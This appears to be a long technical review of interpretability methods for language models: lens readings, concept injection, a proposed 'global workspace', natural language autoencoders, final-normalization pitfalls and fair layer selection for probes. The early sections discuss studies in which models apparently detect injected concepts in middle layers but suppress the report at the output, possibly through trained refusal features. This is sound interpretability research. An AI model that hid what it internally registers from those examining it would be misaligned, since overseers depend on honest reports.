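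For each of nine concepts, the researchers computed a direction from pairs of prompts. One prompt asked the model to talk about the concept, and the other asked it to talk about anything. They added this direction at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first exchange with fixed wording. Then they stopped adding it and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. The reply in the first exchange was the same in every case, so the model couldn't infer the answer from odd wording. Its only evidence was what attention could retrieve from the positions where the direction had been added.

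The probability of "yes" at the output was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. With the logit lens, a difference between the two conditions appeared around layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection was close to 100%. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Whether a researcher concluded that the model had detected the injection would therefore depend on whether they read layer 60 or the output.

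When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added to the prompt a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier internal states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and only to 0.8% without one. The added text must have increased the injection's effect on the answer, because a general push toward "yes" would have produced a much smaller rise. Without an injection, the text roughly quadrupled the odds of "yes", and the same push would have raised the probability with an injection from 0.3% to only about 1.2%.

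The main control was to ask unrelated questions after an injection. Answers to factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they shifted more than answers to the questions about injection. So some of the effect may be that injection tends to change uncertain answers. Injecting random directions of the same length had almost no effect, which makes a general disturbance a less likely explanation.

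Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of the nine concepts they had injected. At layer 62, the logit lens recovered up to 1.66 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept every time. The lens identified "programming" on 99.9% of trials, but never "cats" or "bread". This shows that information about the concept persists, but it is weaker evidence that the model recognizes an injection, because the injected direction could remain in the stored vectors and favor the matching item on the list.

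Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, showed the same drop in the final layers. The helpful document raised Qwen's accuracy to 88.6%, averaged over trials with and without an injection, but lowered Llama's from 75.2% to 37.9%. Since Llama did well without the document, the default "no" in the first experiment isn't a general property of language models.

### How the injection layer changes the result

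Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B at one layer at a time. At layer 0, the strongest injection they used for this test gave 97.3% accuracy after correcting for the model's usual preference for "no". But the injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" about as much for questions whose correct answer was plainly "no" (3.22) as for the question about injected thoughts (3.19), so the apparent detection was a general shift toward "yes".

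A general shift can't help the model identify which of ten sentences contains the injection. The model did this with 88% accuracy for injections at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing, but did no better than chance for injections beyond layer 8. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model needs enough later layers to process the disturbance before it fades.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected in the middle third of their model. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the middle third begins around layer 11, so someone who copied that choice would have found no ability to locate injections. The studies also differ in other ways, including the task and the number of layers altered. Lindsey's detection rate peaked about two thirds of the way through the network, so the best injection layer isn't the same for all models and tasks.

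### A suppressed report or an unfinished computation

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe the model as detecting injections and then suppressing the report. The lens reading alone doesn't establish this. It shows what the output would be if the remaining layers added nothing, but they do add something. Suppose the logit of "yes" is 5 above that of "no" at layer 60, so that "yes" has a probability of about 99% between the two. If the last layers lower the difference by 11, it ends at −6, and the probability is about 0.2%. The subtraction could be a learned denial, or it could be the rest of an ordinary calculation in which an early guess turns out to be poorly supported. (The final norm also rescales middle-layer vectors, so a lens probability of 99% need not mean that the model is 99% confident.)

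The data rule out one simple version of the second explanation. If the last layers pushed toward "no" by the same amount on every trial, the large difference between injected and ordinary trials would mostly remain at the output, apart from the effect of normalization. But without the document, the difference almost disappears, so something in the last layers must reduce it, and the document must weaken that effect.

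Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, checked whether injections produce a middle-layer "yes" regardless of the question in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even on trials where these models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. For ordinary questions with the answer "no", injections lowered the ratio, so the middle-layer "yes" depends on the question.

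A model's report of an injection may only mean that something is unusual. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection and named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. On 29% of trials in one injection setting, it also claimed to feel as if it had hands.

The best evidence for suppression is an experiment by Macar and colleagues (2026), as reported by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Removing directions associated with refusal from Gemma3-27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues also traced a default "no" to a group of features that evidence of an injection can switch off, and they found no detection in base models. Suppression learned in later training is therefore the more likely explanation for Gemma. Nobody has shown that the same features cause the late drop in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Suppression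 and unfinished computation also overlap as explanations, because a default "no" that evidence can overturn is partly both.

### A workspace in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to argue that Claude models have something with functions similar to those of a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a shared system broadcasts it to many specialized processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. They call the workspace-like part of the model the J-space, which consists of the vectors that one can build by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens directions, typically 25 or fewer.

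In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" at a range of layers, then the next piece of "crookedly" in the final layers. When the model was told to work out $3^2-2$ while copying, the lens gave "nine" and, at later layers, "seven".

Interventions support the claim that these readings matter. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in some category, then replaced that item's representation with another item's. Replacing only the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the part outside, even though the part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Removing the strongest J-space directions reduced accuracy on multi-step questions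 to near zero at the highest setting, but hardly affected tasks such as classifying sentiment.

The claim applies only to a band of layers. The study numbers layers from 0 to 100 by relative depth and places the workspace between about 38 and 92. Below 38, the readings are mostly noise. Inside the band, the same word tends to stay at the top of the readings across nearby tokens, which suggests lasting content such as a topic. Above 92, the readings change from token to token and increasingly match the model's next word. Gurnee and colleagues compare these last layers to a motor system. Someone who applied the J-lens only at depth 20 or 96 would find little sign of a workspace in the same model. The boundaries are approximate because the study sampled 25 layers, about 4 points apart.

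Most of the measurements behind these boundaries use the J-lens, so the lack of readable content in the first third of the layers could be an artifact of the lens, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran a test that doesn't need a lens, replacing the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. In early layers, the vector at that position moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one or the other and switched abruptly between them. This is good evidence that something changes at that depth, but it doesn't show that earlier layers lack concepts the model could put into words, and the R-lens results suggest that they may have some.

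### Disputes about the workspace

Neel Nanda leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, he accepts that models store intermediate results in a shared space and reports replicating the main findings in Qwen 3.6 27B. He is less sure of the details of the space's structure, including the layer boundaries, and warns that they may not hold in other models. He also expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

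Erik Hoel's essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* objects that a workspace theory reduced to what a system can report is scientifically trivial. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on words, so it is unsurprising that they affect reports. The objection is weaker against their effect on silent multi-step reasoning. But Ostrow and colleagues' analysis shows that averaging favors directions whose effects are similar in many contexts, so some of the apparent evidence for "broadcasting" could come from how the lens selects directions.

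Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), call the finding a landmark but list important differences from the brain. Human working memory holds 3 or 4 items by most estimates, while the J-space holds about 25 active directions, though many are redundant. The brain also sustains its workspace through recurrent activity, which a standard transformer lacks within a single pass.

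Wang and Reid tested looped models and found a workspace in both Ouro and Huginn, which repeats a core of four layers 16 times. But an intervention that works at one layer of a standard model may fail in these models. Ouro reconstructs its workspace in every loop, so changing the workspace's content requires intervening in all the remaining loops. In Huginn, interventions work only within about two repetitions of the state that the lens targets. The claim that a model has a workspace therefore carries over to looped models better than the claim that the workspace occupies one band of layers.

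*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports a negative result. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token at all 11 layers tested, and worse at predicting later tokens at the one layer where this was tested. The lens was fitted on at most 150 sequences, but that may not be the reason, since Nanda found that ten prompts work well. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and predicting upcoming tokens is a different task from revealing intermediate concepts that never appear in the text. Still, the result is a reason to check a lens on each new model before relying on it.

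### Do multilingual models think in English?

Wendler and colleagues (2024) used lens readings to argue that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they produce a word in another language. When a model is working in French, for instance, the lens might decode its middle layers into English words. This could mean that the model translates its input into English, or only that English words score highest when the lens decodes a concept that isn't tied to any language.

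Nanda explains how the second could happen. Words with the same meaning probably have similar unembedding vectors in every language, and the English vectors may be longer. Suppose a middle-layer vector is (4, 0), where the first coordinate represents smallness and the second represents language. If the unembedding vector is (1.2, 0.3) for "small" and (1, −0.3) for "petit", their logits are 4.8 and 4. The lens ranks "small" first, although the middle-layer vector's language coordinate is zero.

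Lens readings aren't always in English either. At the word "color" in an English prompt, the R-lens gave a Chinese phrase meaning "of color". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues likewise counted the Chinese word for "yes" when they read Qwen's middle layers. If English readings meant that a model thinks in English, these readings would mean that these models think partly in Chinese. Nanda still thinks Claude probably represents concepts in English by default, and suspects that Chinese models use a mixture. The lens readings support only the narrower claim that middle-layer vectors often align better with English tokens than with tokens of the language in use.

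### Descriptions in full sentences

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of words with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. The first turns a vector $x$ into a text $z$, and the second turns the text back into a vector $\hat{x}(z)$. Training reduces the average of

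$$\|x-\hat{x}(z)\|^2$$

so the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the vector.

Each autoencoder describes the residual stream at a single middle-to-late layer, one token position at a time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts the layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An open version in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reads layer 24 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. If a description doesn't mention a plan, one could still be present at another layer or token.

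Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested a description produced while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet. At the end of the first line, the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. This worked only about half the time. One reason they suggest is that the plan may have its main effect at a different layer from the one the autoencoder reads.

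Even at the right layer, the descriptions can be wrong or incomplete. They sometimes invent details, such as naming a king when the text mentions only the dynasty. The autoencoders capture 60% to 80% of the variance in the vectors. Since the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a description could in principle capture 80% of the variance and still omit everything the J-lens finds.

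## Reading before or after the final normalization

The logit lens always includes the final norm, but someone who trains a probe on the last layer or edits the vector there has to choose whether to use the state before or after that norm, and code that uses the wrong one will run without an error.

### What a linear probe can absorb

Llama's RMSNorm divides a vector $x$ by its root mean square, $s(x)$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$. GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a learned shift $\beta$:

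$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)}+\beta,\qquad \sigma(x)=\sqrt{\epsilon+\frac{1}{d}\sum_{l}\big(x_l-\mu(x)\big)^2}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the coordinates and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The gain and the shift are the same for every token.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy et al., 2026) points out that a linear probe can account for every step of the final normalization except the division. If the gain doubles the seventh coordinate, the probe can halve its seventh weight. The shift adds the same amount to every score, which the probe's offset $b$ can cancel. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, so the weights can include it. But the divisor differs from token to token, so no fixed set of weights can reproduce the division.

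The division matters less for yes-or-no verdicts than for rankings. A probe on the normalized vector says yes when $w\cdot x/s(x)+b$ is positive. Since $s(x)$ is always positive, this is the same as

$$w\cdot x+b\,s(x)>0$$

If $b$ is zero, the division never changes the predicted class, but it can change the order of two examples, and therefore the AUROC. Suppose one vector has $w\cdot x=2$ and a divisor of 4, and another has $w\cdot x=1$ and a divisor of 1. The first scores higher before normalization, but the second scores higher afterwards, when the scores are 0.5 and 1.

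Within a single token, all the logits share one divisor. For example, the vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) have root mean squares of 2.89 and 7.51, so RMSNorm with gains of 1 turns them into (1.04, 1.39, 0) and (0.40, 0.53, 1.60). Suppose the unembedding uses the first coordinate as the logit of word A and the second as the logit of word B, and ignores the third. Before normalization, B leads A by 1 in both cases. After it, B leads by 0.35 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, so B is still ahead in the second case but has a lower probability. If the unembedding also multiplied everything by 10, B's probability would be 97% in the first case and 79% in the second.

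### Neurons that act through the divisor

Some neurons in real models have the same effect as the 12 in this example. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied last-layer neurons with unusually large output weights and almost no direct effect on any word's logit. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates, these neurons write almost entirely along about a dozen directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Their output makes the vector longer, so the final norm divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together.

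To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first letting the final norm respond to the altered vector and then holding its divisor at the original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six confidence-regulating neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers found such neurons in several model families, including a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Ablating these neurons changed how confident the model was but seldom changed which word it ranked first.

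Someone who multiplied such a neuron's output by the unembedding would conclude that the neuron does nothing. This method, direct logit attribution, holds the normalization's divisor fixed, and it is also inaccurate for other components. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared its estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small with the effects of subtracting each head's output and recomputing the normalization. The average error was 49% of the average true effect.

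Baroni and colleagues also removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models. They replaced each divisor with a constant, one norm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. On text similar to the models' training data, the loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.10. Ablating the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium raised the loss of the original model but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm.

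The result supports Stolfo and colleagues' explanation, with two reservations. First, ablation also had a much weaker effect in a control model that kept LayerNorm and received the same amount of fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning accounts for part of the decline. Second, once the divisor is constant, a last-layer neuron can affect the output only through the unembedding, which is almost insensitive to these neurons' directions, so the arithmetic predicts an effect of zero as long as fine-tuning hasn't changed those directions. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, as expected if the neurons normally reduce its confidence, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that other changes contributed.

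### When the divisor carries the strength of a belief

In very small transformers, the final norm can do more than adjust general confidence. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 models with about 4,000 parameters each on groups of three tokens. One token stands for a cause with two possible values, and the other two for its effects. If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, seeing one effect makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of the matching value. Seeing two that agree makes the odds 16 to 1, so the log-odds should double.

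After the attention block, one direction in the residual stream encodes which value the evidence favors. The position along this direction is about the same for one effect as for two that agree, because the attention block roughly averages the tokens instead of adding them. The log-odds at the output do grow with the second effect, and most of that growth comes from the division in the final LayerNorm. Someone who read only the direction before the LayerNorm would miss this growth and conclude that the model represents which value is more likely but not how much more likely.

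This works because each token's vector also has a part that identifies the variable, and these parts partly cancel in the average. Suppose the value part has length 1 and the variable part has length 2, at right angles, so the vector's length is $\sqrt{5}=2.24$. Averaging two vectors that agree on the value leaves the value part at 1 and shortens the variable part to 1, so the average has length $\sqrt{2}=1.41$. After each vector is divided by its whole length, the value part is 1.58 times as large in the average as in the original vectors, although it was the same size in the residual stream.

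For effects that the models had never seen together in training, the vector shrank only 67% as much, and the log-odds fell short of double. Information about strength is present before the final normalization, since anything that measures the vector's length could use it. It is missing only from the direction a researcher looking for the belief would naturally read. Mohammadpour and Franke say their results don't transfer directly to large models.

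### A state normalized twice

Common software for running language models returns a list of hidden states, one per layer. The last has usually passed through the final normalization, while the earlier ones have not. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) describes how this affected the submitted version of the paper.

One paper studies questions that a model answers wrongly although the right answer can be decoded from its middle layers. Part of the analysis compares the logits of the right answer and its strongest competitor at the last state. The submitted code took the last entry in the list of states, which was already normalized, and normalized it again. On 50 questions per model, the resulting top word matched that of the model's own output only 16% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. With a single normalization, they matched 96% to 100% of the time.

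A second normalization would change nothing if the gains were all 1, because the first would already have set the root mean square to 1. With other gains, normalizing twice applies the model's learned weighting of the coordinates twice. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4), the gains are 1 and 0.8, and each coordinate is the logit of one word. Normalizing once gives (0.85, 0.91), so the second word has the higher logit. Normalizing again gives (0.97, 0.83), so the first word does.

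The distortion was worst in Qwen2.5-3B, the model with 16% agreement, which was also the subject of one of the paper's more striking claims. Ruscio and Thompson had edited the last state to give the right answer as much support as it typically has when the model answers correctly. In the submitted version, this edit almost never changed which word Qwen2.5-3B ranked first. In the revised version, it put the right answer's first token on top in 90.7% of failures, much as in the other models.

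The researchers have therefore withdrawn their division of models into those that give the right answer too little support and those that give a competitor too much. They now calculate this separately for each question. In the eight main models, the competitor would still win after the edit in 7% to 16% of failures. The extra normalization may not explain the whole reversal, because the revision also changed the prompts and the sample of questions. The claim that the relevant computation takes place in late layers also changed, but mainly because they replaced their patching method.

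The basic observation holds in the revised version. With the logit lens, the right answer was readable in the middle layers in 23% to 42% of failures, meaning it scored higher there than other answers of the same type. The extra normalization affected only the final state, so it could not have distorted readings from the middle layers.

Other recent papers explicitly guard against the mistake. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, normalizes a vector only if it isn't already the output of a normalization layer. *FLIP* (2026), which alters the last state of vision-language models, specifies the state after the final norm and distinguishes it from the last block's raw output. The distinction matters because the method raises every coordinate below a threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the normalized vector (0.40, 0.53, 1.60)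 becomes (0.50, 0.53, 1.60), but the raw vector (3, 4, 12) stays the same.

### Fixed readouts

The choice of state matters most when the readout was trained on one kind of vector and cannot adapt to the other. Du and Ma (2026) found in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* that this choice had distorted one of their own figures, which showed how well a fixed decoder recovers the original words from successive layers of T5-small, a text encoder with six blocks. In the figure, the words appeared to become less readable just before the end.

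The decoder had learned from T5's normalized final states. When Du and Ma gave it the output of the sixth block without normalization, it recovered 61.8% of the words. With the final norm, it recovered all of them. Dividing each token's vector by its own root mean square, without the learned gains, recovered 99.9%. Rescaling the whole text by a single number lowered recovery to 27.0%. The sizes of the token vectors at this site vary widely, with a median root mean square of about 86 and a 99th percentile of about 3,500, so a single divisor large enough for the largest vectors presumably makes all the others tiny.

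They ran a similar test on GPT-2, using the model's own unembedding to predict the next token. The first two rows of the table are their results. The last row combines the same numbers to show what would result from multiplying each hidden state, exactly as the software returns it, by the unembedding.

| Treatment | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state normalized | 22.5% | 21.0% | 12.5% |
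| Every state normalized | 25.9% | 32.3% | 38.6% |
| Only the last state normalized | 22.5% | 21.0% | 38.6% |

The first row suggests that GPT-2's prediction deteriorates over its last layers, the second that it improves steadily, and the third that it forms almost entirely in the last block. Only the second row uses the final norm at every layer, as the model does at its last. But at layer 5, the norm lowered accuracy from 11.6% to 7.2%. The norm's gains and shift suit the last layer's coordinates, which may have a different role earlier in the network.

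The cause of the gap differs between the two models. In T5, dividing each token by its own scale closed nearly all of it. In GPT-2, the division alone cannot change which word ranks first, because all the logits at a position share one divisor. The rise from 12.5% to 38.6% must depend on the other parts of LayerNorm, which are the centering, the gains and the shift. A newly trained linear probe could absorb all three, so the GPT-2 gap reflects applying the unembedding to the wrong state more than it reflects what that state contains.

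### Retrained probes

When researchers train a new probe for each kind of state, the differences are much smaller. Vigneaux and colleagues compared probes for syntax on raw and normalized states in GPT-2. Each probe learns a linear map under which the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the sentence's syntax tree. At the best site, the probe recovered 77.55% of the links from the raw residual stream and 77.41% from normalized copies. The difference exceeded 1.5 points only at the deepest sites, where the raw vectors become much longer. They trained one probe per site, so they can't estimate how much scores vary by chance, but a difference of 0.14 points is negligible for most purposes.

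*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar result for a range of concepts and model families. Probes on hidden states rescaled to length 1 were about as accurate as probes on the raw states, and probes given only the length performed close to chance, so dividing by the length discards almost no useful information about those concepts.

A third comparison provides weaker evidence than it seems. *LLM Microscope* (2025) found virtually identical performance with and without z-scoring, which subtracts a fixed mean from each coordinate and divides by a fixed standard deviation. The paper takes this as a sign that its classifier is insensitive to the size of values across coordinates and examples. But z-scoring divides each coordinate by the same number in every example, so the test can't show whether differences in scale between examples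 matter.

Reading before or after the final normalization has a modest effect on judging whether code is correct. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly revising a partly masked text, and used probes to tell programs that pass their tests from programs that fail. Their early measurements had treated normalization inconsistently, so they measured the last layer again, both before and after normalization. The table gives the AUROCs.

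| Model | Last layer, before the final norm | Last layer, after the final norm | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-flash | 0.684 | 0.698 | 0.800 |
| Stable-DiffCoder | 0.609 | 0.633 | 0.730 |
| DiffuCoder | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.842 |

In LLaDA-flash, the score falls by 0.116 between the best layer and the raw last state. Normalizing the last state recovers 0.014 of this, or about 12%. In Stable-DiffCoder, it recovers about 20%. Most of the decline therefore has some other cause. The true decline may be slightly smaller than the table shows, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same scores they report.

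Even the small improvement may come from the normalization's gains rather than its division. Miglani and colleagues' usual probe is the difference between the average passing vector and the average failing vector. A gain of 2 doubles a coordinate in both the probe and the vector it scores, so that coordinate counts four times as much. Logistic regression could adjust its weights to compensate, but this probe can't.

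Unlike the first two models, DiffuCoder had a lower score after normalization, but the order of operations was also different. For the first two models, the researchers normalized each token's vector and then averaged over tokens. For DiffuCoder, they averaged first and then normalized. Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (10, 0) and (0, 1). Normalizing first gives (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), which average to (0.71, 0.71). Averaging first gives (5, 0.5), which normalizes to (1.41, 0.14), so the second token has little effect on the result. Baroni and colleagues found a similar difference in length in GPT-2 Medium, where the first token's vector is nearly ten times as long as the others. The DiffuCoder test also used different programs and a different kind of probe, so the lower score is weak evidence that normalization hurts in that model.

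### Rebuilding the logits

Anyone with access to a model's weights can find out whether a saved vector comes from before or after the final norm. They can run the model on a few dozen prompts, keep both its logits and the last vector that the software returns, and multiply that vector by the unembedding. If the result matches the logits, the vector has already passed through the final norm. If it matches only after they apply the norm to the vector and multiply again, the saved vector was the raw residual stream.

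Ruscio and Thompson used 50 questions per model for this check. To avoid relying on the software's list, they captured the vector at the input to the final norm and normalized it themselves. A perfect match isn't always possible, because many models run in 16-bit arithmetic. In their additional tests on Qwen3 models, the largest difference in any logit was 0.06 to 0.12, and the top word differed only where two words were exactly tied in the model's own output. Du and Ma, who ran their models in 32-bit arithmetic, reproduced the normalized final state exactly in every text they checked.

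The best check compares both the top words and the sizes of the logits with the model's own. Correlation is too lenient. The doubly normalized states in Ruscio and Thompson's submitted version produced logits that correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or higher in every model, including the one where the top word agreed only 16% of the time. Comparing only the top word misses errors in the divisor, which leave that word unchanged. In the (3, 4, 0) example, skipping the norm still puts word B first, but by 1 instead of 0.35. Some models also transform the logits after the unembedding. Gemma 2 squeezes them into the range from −30 to 30, so a reconstruction that omits this step gets the right top word but the wrong values.

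For a middle layer, the equivalent check is to feed the saved vectors for all token positions into the next layer and run the rest of the model. The logits should match those of the original run, but they won't if the vectors came from a neighboring layer or from a normalized copy.

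## Comparing many sites and choosing one fairly

Researchers rarely know in advance which site to measure, so they usually train a probe at each of many sites and report the best score. That score is partly due to chance, and the effect of chance grows with the number of sites compared.

### The best of 128 worthless probes

Suppose a researcher tests probes on 200 examples, half of them positive, and none of the probes has learned anything. Each probe's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard error of

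$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}}\approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. Reading 4 components in each of 32 layers gives 128 probes. The highest of 128 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.6 standard errors above the mean, so the best probe will score about 59%. A single worthless probe does that well less than 1% of the time, so the result would look significant to anyone who didn't know about the other 127. With 2,000 test examples, the best probe would score only about 53%.

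The true inflation is usually smaller because neighboring layers have similar residual streams, so probes on them make many of the same mistakes. If every pair of scores had a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation would be multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, and the best worthless probe would score about 54.6%. Real correlations vary from pair to pair, so shuffling the labels is an easier way to estimate the inflation.

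*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a search of 29 sites in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the embedding and 28 layers, for a direction that separates true from false statements. The data were 45 pairs like "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". To measure how much choosing the best site inflates the score, Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs, repeated the entire search, and recorded the best AUROC. Over 200 repetitions, the best score averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 only 5% of the time. With the real labels it was 0.938, far higher than luck would explain. By my calculation, the best of 29 independent sites would have averaged about 0.62, so the inflation above the chance level of 0.5 was roughly 30% smaller than it would be for independent sites, though the pairing of sentences may account for some of that difference.

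To test the highest-scoring layer fairly, each shuffle has to repeat the search over layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which probes a 70-billion-parameter model for signs that a response will derail, instead compares each layer with 200 shuffled runs at that layer alone, which doesn't correct for picking the highest. This hardly matters here because accuracy stays between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, but a peak at a single layer would need the stricter test.

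Shuffling estimates the inflation for probes that have learned nothing. To measure it where there is a real signal, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, compared two ways of choosing a layer in models of electrical brain recordings. If $M_s$ is the score at layer $s$ and $\hat{s}$ is the layer with the best validation score, the difference is

$$\pi=\max_s M_s^{\mathrm{test}}-M_{\hat{s}}^{\mathrm{test}}$$

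$\pi$ averaged 0.034 over 36 combinations of model and task, and reached 0.191 in one. In 9 of the 36, the choice of method reversed the comparison between the best layer and the output layer. The average somewhat overstates the inflation, because $\pi$ also grows when the layer chosen on the validation data is a poor one.

Choosing the layer on the test data can inflate accuracy much less than this. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 12 layers in each of 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, with 800 examples per task. Choosing the layer on the test data would have raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

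### Choosing first and testing afterwards

A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping related examples together.
2. Train the same kind of probe at every candidate site, with the same examples, number of inputs and regularization.
3. Choose the site with the best validation score, and score its probe once on the test set.
4. Report the whole layer sweep with confidence intervals, alongside the test score.

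How researchers split their data into training and validation sets can decide a result by itself. Subhnil and colleagues studied reasoning failures by sampling several attempts at each mathematics problem. When they split the data by attempt, 97.6% of the validation attempts shared a problem with the training set. They were testing whether a probe overlooks some kinds of wrong answer more often than others, and had decided beforehand to count only differences above 0.08. In the smaller of their two models, the difference was 0.085 when they split by attempt and 0.037 when they split by problem.

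Treating sites equally in the second step requires care because they differ in width and scale. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a linear probe on a layer's MLP activations has 3.5 times as many weights as one on the residual stream. A fixed random matrix can project the wider vectors down to the same number of dimensions. Regularization usually adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ for large weights, and the same $\lambda$ constrains probes more at some sites than at others. If the vectors at one site are ten times as large, the weights there can be ten times smaller, which makes the penalty 100 times smaller. Rescaling every coordinate to have the same spread on the training data removes most of this difference.

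When data are scarce, cross-validation can replace a separate validation set. Acharya and colleagues split their examples into three parts and tested on each in turn, choosing the layer using the other two. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data, so the choice can't inflate scores on the evaluation sets.

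The sweep in the fourth step is worth reporting because the best layer is hard to guess. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) scanned GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, an older text encoder, for signs of social bias. On the easier data, every layer scored close to 1. On the harder data, the best layer was the first or second in five of eight cases, and it beat the last layer by 0.9 to 6.0 points. The smallest of these gains means little by itself, since the best layer can never score below the last. The truth directions that change from layer to layer are another reason to report the score at every layer.

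### Layer 23, or layers 23 and 24?

Subhnil and colleagues needed to choose a site before studying reasoning failures. They trained a probe at each layer of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to predict, partway through a solution, whether the final answer would be right. They scored the probes on the middle steps, because early steps mainly reflect the problem's difficulty and the final step reflects the model's commitment to an answer. The scores formed a broad plateau in the upper-middle layers and peaked at layer 23 in both models. After trying groups of 2, 3, 5 and 8 adjacent layers, they chose layers 23 and 24 together. The table gives the AUROCs with 95% intervals.

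| Model | Layer 23 alone | Layers 23 and 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7264 (0.7079 to 0.7445) | 0.7245 (0.7047 to 0.7432) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7124 (0.6933 to 0.7295) | 0.7149 (0.6960 to 0.7326) |

Adding layer 24 to layer 23 lowers the score by 0.002 in one model and raises it by about as much in the other. Subhnil and colleagues conclude that they can't distinguish the pair from layer 23 alone. The interval at layer 23 also overlaps those of most neighboring layers, so the sweep supports a claim about the upper-middle layers but not about layer 23 specifically. The amount of information about the answer that a given type of probe can use, which is another measure, peaked at layer 28 in the 4B model and layer 18 in the 8B model.

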